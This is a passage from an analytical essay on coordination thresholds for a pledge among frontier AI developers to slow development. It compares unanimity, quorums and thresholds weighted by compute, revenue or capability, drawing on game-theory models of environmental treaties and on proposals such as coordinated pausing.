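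The author was least sure about including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers there might face closer government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job, in a country with fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. But leaving them out might put off Western researchers who feared handing the lead to China. The author asked readers whether any version without Chinese participation would be worthwhile.

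A real petition gives some idea of how hard the condition would be to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* as of 28 July:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because the employee numbers come from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz adds that a substantial number signed at Meta and that xAI was conspicuously missing. With *N* at 100, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have passed easily, and xAI alone would have blocked the pledge. But the petition didn't ask its signers to give up anything, so fewer employees would presumably join a walkout. xAI's absence may not be permanent. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but he endorsed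 Amodei's essay six weeks later.

Even a successful walkout might not slow the labs much. The pledge would bind only the people who signed, and 100 people are less than 2% of Anthropic's staff by the LinkedIn count. The commenter who estimated the gap between labs also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers but conceded that researchers might not have such influence for much longer. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, though people still chose most of the research goals.

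The author thought the pledge could be useful even if it never took effect. A high number of signatures would show the government how worried researchers were, and a low number would be evidence against leaving the industry to regulate itself.

### When one developer loses by joining

The five developers in the example all gain from a complete pledge, so each has a reason to sign. Suppose instead that E's cost of restraint is 6 rather than 3, perhaps because E has borrowed heavily and needs new products to repay its lenders. A complete pledge would now give E 5 − 6 = −1, so E refuses to sign and all five get 0.

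E could make the same decision at the original cost if it thought the danger was small. If it valued each participant's restraint at 0.4 instead of 1, it would expect 2 − 3 = −1 from the complete pledge. A developer that would benefit from the pledge might also refuse, to bargain for a concession. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because several of the countries it names have not signed or ratified it.

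When E's cost is 6, a complete pledge is no longer the best outcome for the group. It would give A to D 2 each and E −1, for a total of 7. A pledge among A to D alone would give them 1 each and E 4, for a total of 8, and all five would be better off than with no pledge. The unanimity rule prevents this smaller pledge from taking effect.

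## The case for a quorum of signatories

A quorum of four would let A to D start without E, whose cost of 6 would prevent a unanimous pledge from taking effect. The drafters also don't need to know in advance which developer will refuse. If they expected E to refuse and required unanimity only among A to D, the pledge would still fail if B refused instead. With a quorum of any four of the five, it would take effect in either case.

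A quorum of four allows only one refusal. If D also had to give up 6 to show restraint, only A, B and C would be willing to sign, and the pledge would not take effect. Lowering the quorum to three wouldn't help, because each of the three signers would give up 3 and get only 3 back. The pledge would still create a total gain of 6, but D and E would get all of it, 3 each, so A, B and C would have no reason to sign.

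### Why the pledge settles at four

Suppose now that restraint costs every developer 3, so all five would gain if they all signed. With a quorum of four, A's payoff depends on the others as follows.

| Others who have signed | A signs | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Signing never left A worse off under the unanimity rule, but under a quorum it can. If the other four have signed, the pledge binds them with or without A, so A gets 4 by refusing and only 2 by joining. Likewise, if all five had signed and were free to withdraw, any one of them would gain by leaving. The remaining four would then stay, because the pledge would lapse with three signers and the second leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The pledge therefore settles at four signers, with a total payoff of 8, compared with 10 under unanimity.

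The developers still have to settle which of them stays out. The outsider gets 4 and each signer gets 1, so every developer wants to be the outsider, but if two insist on staying out, all five get nothing. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The outsider's place goes to whichever developer first convinces the rest that it will never sign, and a pledge should not reward that. The contest disappears if one developer is known to be unwilling to sign, as when E's cost is 6, because A to D then know that the pledge needs all of them.

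### How large a stable group can be

Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. The paper used two models. In the first, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behavior of outsiders are determined together. In the second, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector, but a punishment is ruled out if they would all prefer to call it off. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

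The five-developer example is a special case of a simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), in which all countries are identical. If *z* countries cooperate, each outsider gets *bz* and each cooperating country gets *dz* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating. Each additional participant adds *b* to an outsider's payoff and *d* to a participant's. In the example, *b* and *d* are 1 and *c* is 3.

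Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for the group, while the outsiders choose separately. Barrett assumes that signatories keep their promises. A group of *k* signatories gains by cooperating only if *dk* is greater than *c*, so the smallest group that will cooperate has the first whole number of members above *c*/*d*. Once that group exists, no outsider gains by joining it. For the five developers, *c*/*d* is 3, so the stable number of signatories is four.

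In this model, four developers sign without any clause setting that number. The fourth stays because, if it left, the other three would gain nothing by holding back and would give up. Barrett interprets the stable number as the minimum participation level that a treaty would prescribe. A quorum of four would thus formalize what the signers would do anyway.

If all five developers must sign and E refuses, A to D are supposed to race on and get 0 each. But they could drop the unanimity rule, sign a new pledge among themselves and get 1 each. If E expects them to do so, it can refuse without expecting to prevent a pledge. Barrett rules out threats that the countries making them would all prefer not to carry out, a requirement he calls "collective rationality". By this standard, five developers with these payoffs cannot sustain a unanimous pledge.

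A unanimity rule is more believable if it is hard to rewrite, for example because a new agreement would take a year to negotiate. It is also more believable if an outsider would do enough damage to the signers. When E would take business worth 2 from each of the four signers, they really would abandon the pledge if E refused to sign. Unanimity is most believable when a partial pledge would leave its signers worse off than no pledge, while a quorum is most useful when they would still come out ahead.

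Barrett also finds, less intuitively, that stable groups shrink as cooperation becomes more valuable. Suppose each developer's restraint were worth 2 to everyone instead of 1. Then *c*/*d* would be 1.5 and the stable number would be two. Each of the two signers would get 4 − 3 = 1 and each of the three outsiders would get 4, for a total of 14, compared with 35 under a complete pledge. This pledge achieves 40% of the possible gain, down from 80% for the original pledge of four. The group shrinks because even a pair now gains by holding back, so the others can leave without ending the pledge.

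The result also gets worse with more developers. With 20 developers and the original payoffs, the stable number would still be four, and the pledge would produce a total payoff of 68 out of a possible 340. Frontier AI has few developers, which helps. But on this model, people who think restraint is extremely valuable should expect a smaller voluntary group, unless something other than the threat of collapse keeps developers in.

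Barrett warned against applying the theory to companies without care. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign contracts that courts enforce, and where it doesn't, they may be unable to negotiate openly. His main conclusion is that treaties are limited by countries that never join, not by members that cheat. Enforceable contracts would not solve that problem, because a court cannot hold a company to a contract it never signed.

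### Choosing the number

Even countries that don't plan to sign a treaty often accept a minimum number of members for it to take effect, according to a three-stage model in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003). Countries first set the minimum, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In the model, only some countries join, and the minimum they chose holds the treaty together.

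A company's support for a quorum is poor evidence that the company will join. If the cost to E, the reluctant developer, is 6, E gets 0 under a threshold of five and 4 under a threshold of four. E would therefore vote for a quorum of four and then not sign. A to D would also vote for it, since they would get 1 instead of 0.

All five developers could instead vote for unanimity if each had a cost of 3, as long as they believed that nobody would refuse and that the other four would not go ahead without a holdout. A threshold of five would give each of them 2. Under a threshold of four, each could expect 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 if all were equally likely to be the outsider.

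In practice, developers don't know one another's costs. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, simulated a climate treaty under this kind of uncertainty. Countries differ along a continuous scale in how much they would benefit, and all decide at the same time whether to ratify. Those whose benefit is above a critical level do so. According to Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, the best threshold, as a share of all countries, depended on how benefits were distributed among them but changed little with the number of countries or the cost of taking part. If the same is true of AI, it is more important for the drafters of a pledge to know how benefits are distributed among developers than to know how many developers there are.

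Kohnz's model is similar to the five-developer example. A country that pollutes gains a private benefit but lowers every country's payoff by 1, including its own. The private benefit is low for some countries and high for others, and each country learns its own benefit only after the countries have set the threshold. A higher threshold reduces pollution if the treaty takes effect, but makes the treaty less likely to take effect.

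The best threshold depends on whether the high-benefit countries can be persuaded to ratify. If their private benefit is smaller than the combined harm their pollution does to all countries, the best threshold is normally 100%. If their benefit is larger, they will not ratify under any threshold, and the best threshold is the lowest at which the low-benefit countries will still ratify. For the five developers, the combined harm is 5, which favors unanimity if every developer's cost is 3 and a quorum if some of them might have a cost of 6.

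Suppose each developer's cost has a 60% chance of being 3 and a 40% chance of being 6, and each developer knows only its own cost. Developer A's cost is 3, and it expects every rival with the same cost to sign. With a quorum of four, A gains 1 by signing if exactly three others sign (a probability of about 35%) and loses 2 by signing if all four others sign (about 13%). The expected gain of 0.35 is larger than the expected loss of 0.26, so A signs. The pledge then takes effect about 34% of the time, compared with 8% under unanimity.

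If each rival is instead 80% likely to have the lower cost, both probabilities are about 41%, and the expected loss is twice the expected gain, so A does better to stay out and hope that the other four sign. Kohnz finds that the best threshold rises with the share of countries that are easy to persuade. A quorum is therefore better suited to an industry where many developers are reluctant than to one where nearly all are willing, because there it mostly lets a developer benefit from the pledge without signing.

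Kohnz finds that when some countries will never ratify, ratifying one after another produces a lower expected gain than ratifying all at once, because some willing countries learn from the early decisions that they don't need to join. That is a reason for developers to sign on the same day, as the six companies did at the White House, instead of adding their names to an open register.

### Whether the group can grow

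Supporters of a quorum can point out that a pledge can grow beyond its minimum size. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their participation clauses require. He suggests that the clause usually helps countries coordinate, and that something else deals with free riders.

In the basic example, once four developers have signed, the fifth gets 4 by staying out and would get only 2 by joining. It has no reason to join unless the signers reduce its payoff from staying out by more than 2. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, penalizes staying out by restricting trade between members and non-members. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which has no mechanism to deter free riders. For AI, governments might buy only from developers that had signed, or cloud companies might refuse to rent chips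 to one that had not. To get a developer like E to join, whose cost of restraint is 6, such measures would have to reduce the payoff from staying out by more than 5.

The pledge could gain members without penalties if the danger came mainly from the last unrestrained developer. If, in the example, the fifth participant added 4 to everyone's safety, E would join voluntarily at a cost of 3, but not at a cost of 6. E's costs could also fall later, for instance after it repaid its lenders.

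Meanwhile, E keeps developing. A four-member pledge gives each signer a gain of only 1, so they benefit only while E takes business worth less than 1 from each. A quorum works best when the likely outsider is well behind, or when the pledge is short enough to expire before the outsider catches up.

### When the wrong members sign

A head count gives every signature equal weight. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications, received the fiftieth in October 2020, and entered into force in January 2021 without any of the nine nuclear-armed states. Its members promise never to develop, possess or use nuclear weapons, but most had already given up the right to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The newer treaty places no obligation on the states that have nuclear weapons, though its supporters hope it will stigmatize them.

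A pledge that takes effect once "any four AI companies" sign could have the same problem. Four firms that only adapt other companies' models would give up almost nothing by signing, since they were never going to train a frontier model, and the pledge would take effect while A to E kept racing. The parties with the least to give up will tend to sign first. A closed list, such as "any four of these five developers", keeps such firms from filling the quorum. It helps less if the five differ greatly in size, because the one that hasn't signed may have half of the world's frontier compute. Some treaties address this by weighting members by size as well as counting them.

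A quorum can also require particular members. Kohnz notes that the 1946 whaling convention needed six of its 14 signatories to ratify, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the other nine could be the sixth.

A pledge could use the same device to require "four of the five, including A". This works as well as a plain quorum if E is the reluctant developer, but if A is, the pledge fails, as it would under unanimity. Naming a developer gives it a veto, so drafters have reason to name only those whose absence would make everyone else's restraint pointless. The whaling negotiators judged that there were at least five such countries. In AI there might be two or three such developers, depending on how quickly the others could catch up.

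### Proposals for AI that start with a group

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme that several developers could begin without waiting for a global agreement. They wanted it to cover "multiple (ideally all)" frontier developers. It works in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
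2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other participants learn of the failure and pause similar work of their own. They also restrict access to similar models that they have already released and withhold related research.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

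One failed test at B would stop related work at A, C and D. Nobody pauses until a test fails, so developers give up less by joining than they would under an immediate slowdown. But the temptation to stay out remains, because the expected losses and benefits shrink by the same proportion. If a failure has a 20% chance, the expected loss from taking part falls from 3 to 0.6, and the expected value of each developer's restraint falls from 1 to 0.2.

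Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
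| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

They rank the voluntary version last, although it would be the easiest to start. It has no reliable way to secure compliance, and they warn that a single developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm.

The pausing agreement adds contractual penalties and an independent arbitrator. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign it, and note that a developer could still break the contract and pay the fine. If all five developers had signed, one that broke the contract would gain 2, so a fine larger than 2 would keep all five in and raise the total from 8 to 10. But a developer that foresaw the fine could avoid it by never signing, which is Barrett's point about the limits of enforcement.

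A variation would use an existing group. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Alaga and Schuett recommended that it make pausing a condition of membership. The commitment would then start with four companies and extend to every company that joined. Meta and xAI were not founders, and the rule could bring in such companies only if they valued membership more than they disliked the duty to pause.

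Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it would be useful and reasonably feasible. Every participant would authorize the same organization to test its models and to notify the other participants if a model failed. They suggested ARC Evals, which later became METR. The White House Accord includes part of this arrangement, since each company promises to have an independent external auditor or evaluator. But the reported terms don't require the companies to use the same auditor, to let it warn their rivals, or to pause after a warning.

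They add that developers might accept such an auditor only if their main competitors also took part, but none of the four versions sets a minimum number of participants. A quorum could set one. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor, and all the contracts would take effect once four developers had signed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement for a coalition of governments led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22 and track the chips needed for them. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.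 The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others.

Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China essential because most frontier development takes place there. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Including China would therefore add perhaps a year and a half, which is a large gain but much less than the decades they think a halt might need to last.

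For that reason they want the coalition to grow until it covers every country. They expect most states to follow the two powers for security and access to AI infrastructure, and they propose economic sanctions for those that resist. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project outside it. These measures would deal with free riders much better than a quorum of companies could by itself. Four developers can agree to hold back without the fifth, but they would need governments to impose most of the penalties that might make it join.

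## The case for a share of compute, revenue or capability

A weighted threshold is met when the signers together hold a set share of compute, revenue or capability, regardless of how many have signed. Suppose the five developers now differ in size, with A holding 35% of their combined compute, B 25%, C 20%, D 12% and E 8%. Each still loses 3 by holding back. Every developer gains 0.05 for each percentage point of compute belonging to those that hold back, so a developer with a fifth of the compute still adds 1 to everyone's payoff.

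With a quorum of three, C, D and E could start the pledge. They cover 40% of the compute, so each would get 2 − 3 = −1 while A and B kept racing with the other 60%. If A, B and C signed instead, they would cover 80% and each would get 4 − 3 = 1. Both groups have three members, but the smaller developers lose by pledging. In this example signers gain whenever they cover more than 60% of the compute, so a threshold of two-thirds guarantees that they gain. A quorum would have to be four to guarantee the same, but that would block the pledge among A, B and C, which benefits all three.

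A weighted threshold also lets the pledge take effect without signatures that matter little. A's restraint is worth 8.75 to the five developers together and E's is worth 2, but each gives up 3 by holding back. The group therefore does better if E stays out, as long as E stays small.

However, the assumption of equal costs makes the rule look better than it is. If the total cost of 15 fell on developers in proportion to their compute, A would bear 5.25 and gain only 5 from a complete pledge. A, whose signature matters most, would then be the only developer to lose by signing.

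### Agreements that take effect at a set share

Governments have used weighted thresholds for decades, usually together with a minimum number of members.

| Agreement | Condition | Adopted | Condition met | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals | 1987 | By 1 January 1989 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | November 2004 | 16 February 2005 |
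| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | 5 October 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling | 15 states with 40% of merchant shipping tonnage, and recycling capacity equal to 3% of their tonnage | May 2009 | June 2023 | 26 June 2025 |
| National Popular Vote compact | US states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes | First state in 2007 | Not yet (222 votes) | – |

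The Montreal Protocol started on the earliest date its drafters allowed. Under *Article 16*, the entry clause published by the UN Environment Programme, it would begin on 1 January 1989 if eleven countries with the required share of consumption had ratified by then, and otherwise 90 days after they had. A treaty-series note in Qanoon, an Omani legal database, confirms that enough countries ratified in time. Eleven is a small number of countries for a global treaty, so the share of consumption was the harder requirement to meet. The protocol's trade restrictions also contributed to its prompt start.

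The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect. The UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* counts any party to the climate convention toward the required 55 parties, but only industrial countries toward the required 55% of emissions. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, notes that the protocol reached the required number of countries very early but met the emissions threshold later.

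The American withdrawal delayed the Kyoto Protocol. The United States accounted for 36% of the 1990 emissions and Russia for 17%, according to the Sun Journal. While the United States was a likely member, Russia had no veto, since the others could have reached 83% without it. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries had 64%, which was enough for the treaty to take effect, but without Russia they had at most 47%, which was not. The United States therefore never had a veto of its own, but its withdrawal gave Russia one. According to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, Russia's ratification had become vital. Russia joined in November 2004 as the 128th party and raised the share to 61.6%.

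The Paris Agreement used almost the same thresholds as Kyoto and was in force within eleven months. WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle* reported that 74 parties, with 58.82% of emissions between them, had joined when the agreement crossed the threshold. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* now lists 194 parties out of a possible 198. The speed is weak evidence for the threshold, though, because joining Paris was easier. Each country chooses its own target, whereas Kyoto imposed binding cuts on industrial countries. A harder pledge may not pass a 55% threshold as quickly.

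The Hong Kong Convention, which regulates how shipyards break up old vessels, shows why drafters might want several conditions at once. Even if many shipowners' countries signed, they could achieve nothing without the countries that dismantle ships. Bangladesh, a major recycler, and Liberia, which registers a large fleet, met the last of the conditions by joining on the same day in June 2023, according to *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention* by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects ships, put the totals at 22 states, 45.81% of tonnage and 3.31% for recycling. The recycling condition was met only narrowly, and each large fleet that joins raises the amount required, because signers must have recycling capacity in proportion to their own fleets. The IMO's later *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* lists 24 parties with 57.15% of tonnage.

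Frontier AI is similarly divided between developers and their suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so a pledge could take effect only once a set share of developers and, separately, a set share of their suppliers have joined. The Hong Kong Convention took 14 years to meet its three conditions, which suggests that a pledge should have no more conditions than it needs.

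The National Popular Vote compact is the purest example of a weighted threshold, since it counts only electoral votes. Member states promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but the promise takes effect only when members hold a majority of the Electoral College (Washington Examiner, *Spanberger’s Virginia joins the campaign to end the Electoral College*, 2026). Virginia's governor signed it in April 2026 (Lopez, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026). That brought the total to 222 votes from 19 jurisdictions, according to the League of Women Voters' *National Popular Vote*, which lists six more states, with 65 votes, as the best prospects for the missing 48. Without Pennsylvania's 19 votes, the other five would add 46, two short, so one state could stall the compact even though no state has a formal veto.

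Once members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact hold 270 electoral votes, they can decide who becomes president whatever the other states do. No share of frontier compute below 100% gives developers the same control over the pace of AI development. If developers with 51% of it slow down, the rest can still carry on.

### Which developers can block the threshold

With these invented shares, whether A has a veto depends on the exact threshold. At two-thirds, A has a veto because B, C, D and E together hold only 65%, and none of the others has one. At 60%, A loses its veto because the other four can bring the pledge into effect without it.

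A developer without a veto can still matter a great deal, and the Shapley-Shubik index measures how much. Suppose the five developers sign one at a time. In every possible order, exactly one signature takes the total past the threshold, and the developer who adds it is pivotal. If they sign in the order E, C, B, A, D, the running total goes 8, 28, 53, 88, so A is pivotal at a two-thirds threshold. A developer's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

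Five developers can sign in 120 orders, and A occupies each position in 24 of them. A is pivotal in all 48 orders where it signs fourth or fifth, because no group reaches two-thirds without A, and A plus any three others always does. If A signs third, it is pivotal when the two developers before it have a combined share of at least 32%. Four of the six possible pairs do, which adds 16 orders. A is never pivotal when it signs first or second, so its index is 64 ÷ 120, or about 0.53.

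| Developer | Share of compute | Index at two-thirds | Index at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| B | 25% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 20% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| D | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| E | 8% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Power doesn't follow size closely. At a two-thirds threshold, A has more than half of the power with about a third of the compute. C and D have equal power, although C is much larger, because whenever adding C to a group would meet the threshold, adding D would too. E has almost no power because it is pivotal only when A and B have signed and C and D have not.

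The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, though real developers would not join at random, and it leaves out what each company wants. A veto is harmless if its holder is eager to sign, and a small developer can become decisive once a large one has refused. With a 60% threshold, if A announces that it will never sign, the other four hold 65% of the compute and all of them must sign. E, with 8%, can then block the pledge, much as Russia could block Kyoto.

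A 60% threshold also lets A and B start a pledge by themselves, since together they hold exactly 60%. They would break even, and the three others would get 3 each. Also requiring at least three members, as the treaties do on a larger scale, would prevent that.

### Compute

The best public estimates of compute by company come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lists xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI. The last column converts the central estimates into shares.

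| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Under the central estimates, no developer could block a two-thirds threshold alone. The four developers whose heads endorsed slower development in September had a combined share of 84%, enough for the pledge to take effect without Meta. But the intervals around these estimates are wide enough to change who has a veto. If Google DeepMind was at the top of its range and the others were at their central values, it had 36% and could block the pledge. At the bottom of its range, it had 18%, too little to block the pledge alone.

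Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the uncertainty. OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centers, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that figure into a number of chips. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. For Google DeepMind and Meta, outsiders have to guess how much of the parent company's hardware goes to frontier AI rather than to uses like advertising.

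The estimates also depend on what counts as a developer's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this computing in its estimate for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not in its estimate for OpenAI, which does not. Counting it differently could change either company's estimate by 10 to 25%. Opening developers' records to an auditor would remove some of this uncertainty, but a rule would still have to define what counts.

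Compute is nonetheless the easiest of the three weights to defend. Chips are physical, take money and time to acquire, and draw power that outsiders can estimate. Their quantities can also be added up, so each developer's share can be calculated. The main objection is that a developer's share of chips doesn't measure its part in the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users, but two companies with equal compute would have equal weight even if one used most of it for research and the other for serving customers.

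A narrower measure could count only the compute used to make models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload, convert different chips to a common unit and publish how much compute goes to such work. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, but the same figures could serve as weights. They worry most that companies under a slowdown would understate their capability research by moving it to outside computers or labeling it as something else, whereas a reluctant company under a weighted threshold would want to overstate it.

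A developer might also gain a veto by adding compute. Suppose the threshold is two-thirds of total compute and a developer holds 30 of 100 units. If it adds slightly more than 5 units and nobody else grows, it holds more than a third of the new total and can block the pledge. This would require it to expand by about one-sixth, whereas OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025.

Better algorithms are also weakening the link between compute and capability. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. If a threshold is weighted by compute, a developer's 8% share of the chips may therefore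 not match its share of the risk.

The drafters must also define the total against which the share is measured. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concluded that frontier labs probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, so a threshold of two-thirds of world compute would not be met even if all five developers signed. A threshold based on the five alone leaves out Chinese companies, though including them might not change much, since they own just over 5% of the world's AI compute according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A pledge could therefore meet almost any compute threshold without them. That helps if the aim is to get the pledge started, but it is a defect if Chinese companies are close behind the signatories.

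### Revenue

Revenue reflects what a developer has at stake commercially, so it is a fair guide to how much restraint would cost, but a poorer guide to how dangerous the developer's research is. Revenue is also convenient to use because accountants already measure it and listed companies must report it.

But two sets of honest accounts can give a developer different weights toward a threshold. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) at about $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's.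 *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found the lower figure unchanged two months later, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's at $81 billion. OpenAI therefore had 38% of the two companies' combined revenue if its sales were counted by its own method, or 46% if they were counted by Anthropic's.

Revenue shares also shift faster than developers could negotiate a pledge. Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined revenue rose from about 15% at the start of 2025 to 30% a year later and 62% by August 2026, based on figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A revenue threshold that gave OpenAI a veto at the start of 2025 could have given Anthropic one by August 2026.

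A revenue threshold would give almost no weight to some developers. You and Bye note that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, and the specialized Chinese labs each had annualized revenue below $1 billion. xAI would count for little even though it had a tenth of the five developers' compute. Google and Meta could count for too much, since they earn most of their money from advertising, and somebody would have to decide how much of it counts as AI revenue.

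### Capability

Capability is the measure closest to what a pledge is meant to restrain. A developer with few chips and few customers can still be only months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best openly released model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber capabilities. The same page puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. A developer like Z.ai would therefore count for far more under a threshold weighted by capability than under one weighted by revenue or compute.

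Nobody knows how to measure a *share* of capability. Shares depend on where an index sets zero, and that choice is arbitrary. In May, the best models from OpenAI and Meta scored 160 and 155 on the ECI index, which would give OpenAI 51% of the two companies' total. If the index had started at 150 instead of zero, the same models would have scored 10 and 5, and OpenAI would have had 67%. Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*: no existing measure guarantees that one extra point means the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Without that guarantee, the same five-point gap between two developers could represent a larger difference in capability at one part of the scale than at another.

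The scores are also imprecise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the leaders' May pace of 13.6 points a year, that interval spans six months of progress. Public scores omit models that a company uses internally but has not released.

In November, Pachocki of OpenAI suggested a different measure, pretraining loss (or perplexity), which shows how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to set common limits based on this and other measurements. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought pretraining loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much recent progress came from using compute more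 efficiently.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described its weaknesses. Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 would have counted as stronger than o3 because its loss was lower, but it scored 137 against o3's 149.

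Kaplan also warned that developers could very easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have a worse loss but could still be extremely capable. They add that Pachocki's own list of difficulties begins with comparing loss across labs. All of them were discussing limits on models, where a developer gains by appearing weak. A weighted threshold would reward appearing strong, which is harder to fake, but the problem of comparison is worse for a weight because a weight depends entirely on comparing developers.

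| Weight | What it tracks | Who can observe it | How fast it shifts | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Capacity for research and for serving users | Outsiders roughly, auditors better | Totals multiply yearly, shares move more slowly | Rent extra chips, or relabel what they do |
| Revenue | Commercial stake | Investors and accountants | Shares can double in a year | Change how it books partner sales |
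| Capability | Closeness to dangerous systems | Anyone, for released models; only the developer, for the rest | With each new model | Withhold models or train for the test |

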